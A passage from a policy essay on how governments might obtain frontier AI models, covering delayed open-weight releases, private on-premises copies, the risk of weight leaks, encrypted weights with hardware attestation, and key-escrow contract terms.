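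A delay also reduces the marginal risk, as long as other open models are only three or four months behind, because attackers can already download something about as capable by the time the developer publishes. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, the delayed American release would be the strongest model available to attackers. A developer should therefore test the model against what is public at the time before deciding whether to publish it, instead of promising a fixed date years ahead.

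#### Contracts for private copies

Some governments already use private copies of models whose weights are unpublished. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for researchers at three American nuclear weapons laboratories. Google sells a version of Gemini that runs on a customer's own servers, even without an internet connection, and named Singapore's government technology agency among its first customers. Mistral has licensed models with unpublished weights, such as Mistral Medium 3, to customers who host them.

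These contracts serve officials, researchers or company staff. A service for a whole population would require monitoring many more users for misuse, and the developer would probably want a higher fee or strict rules on filtering.

Private copies can also leak. In early 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed version of a model that Mistral had shared privately. Each additional copy increases the risk. If 30 governments each held one and each copy had a 2% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 45%. A leak has the same consequences as publication, except that the weights come without a licence, documentation or safety test.

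Encryption can lower this risk. The developer delivers encrypted weights, and recent Nvidia GPUs can prove to a key server that they are running approved software. The server then releases the key, and the GPUs decrypt the weights only inside protected memory, where the machine's administrators cannot copy them. But whoever controls the key server can also stop the model. If the developer controls the server, a state that runs the model in its own building is hardly more independent than a customer who buys access.

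A contract could require an independent agent inside the country to hold the key and keep releasing it if the developer goes bankrupt, ends the service or receives a foreign order to stop. Software companies have long used similar escrow arrangements for source code. The state should also ask for the right to fine-tune the model, let outside testers examine it, and keep running the last version after the contract ends.

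An American developer might be unable to agree to all of this, because an export order like the one in June could block it from delivering a private copy or later updates. If a copy were already installed abroad, with a key held there, residents could at least keep using it during a dispute between the two governments.
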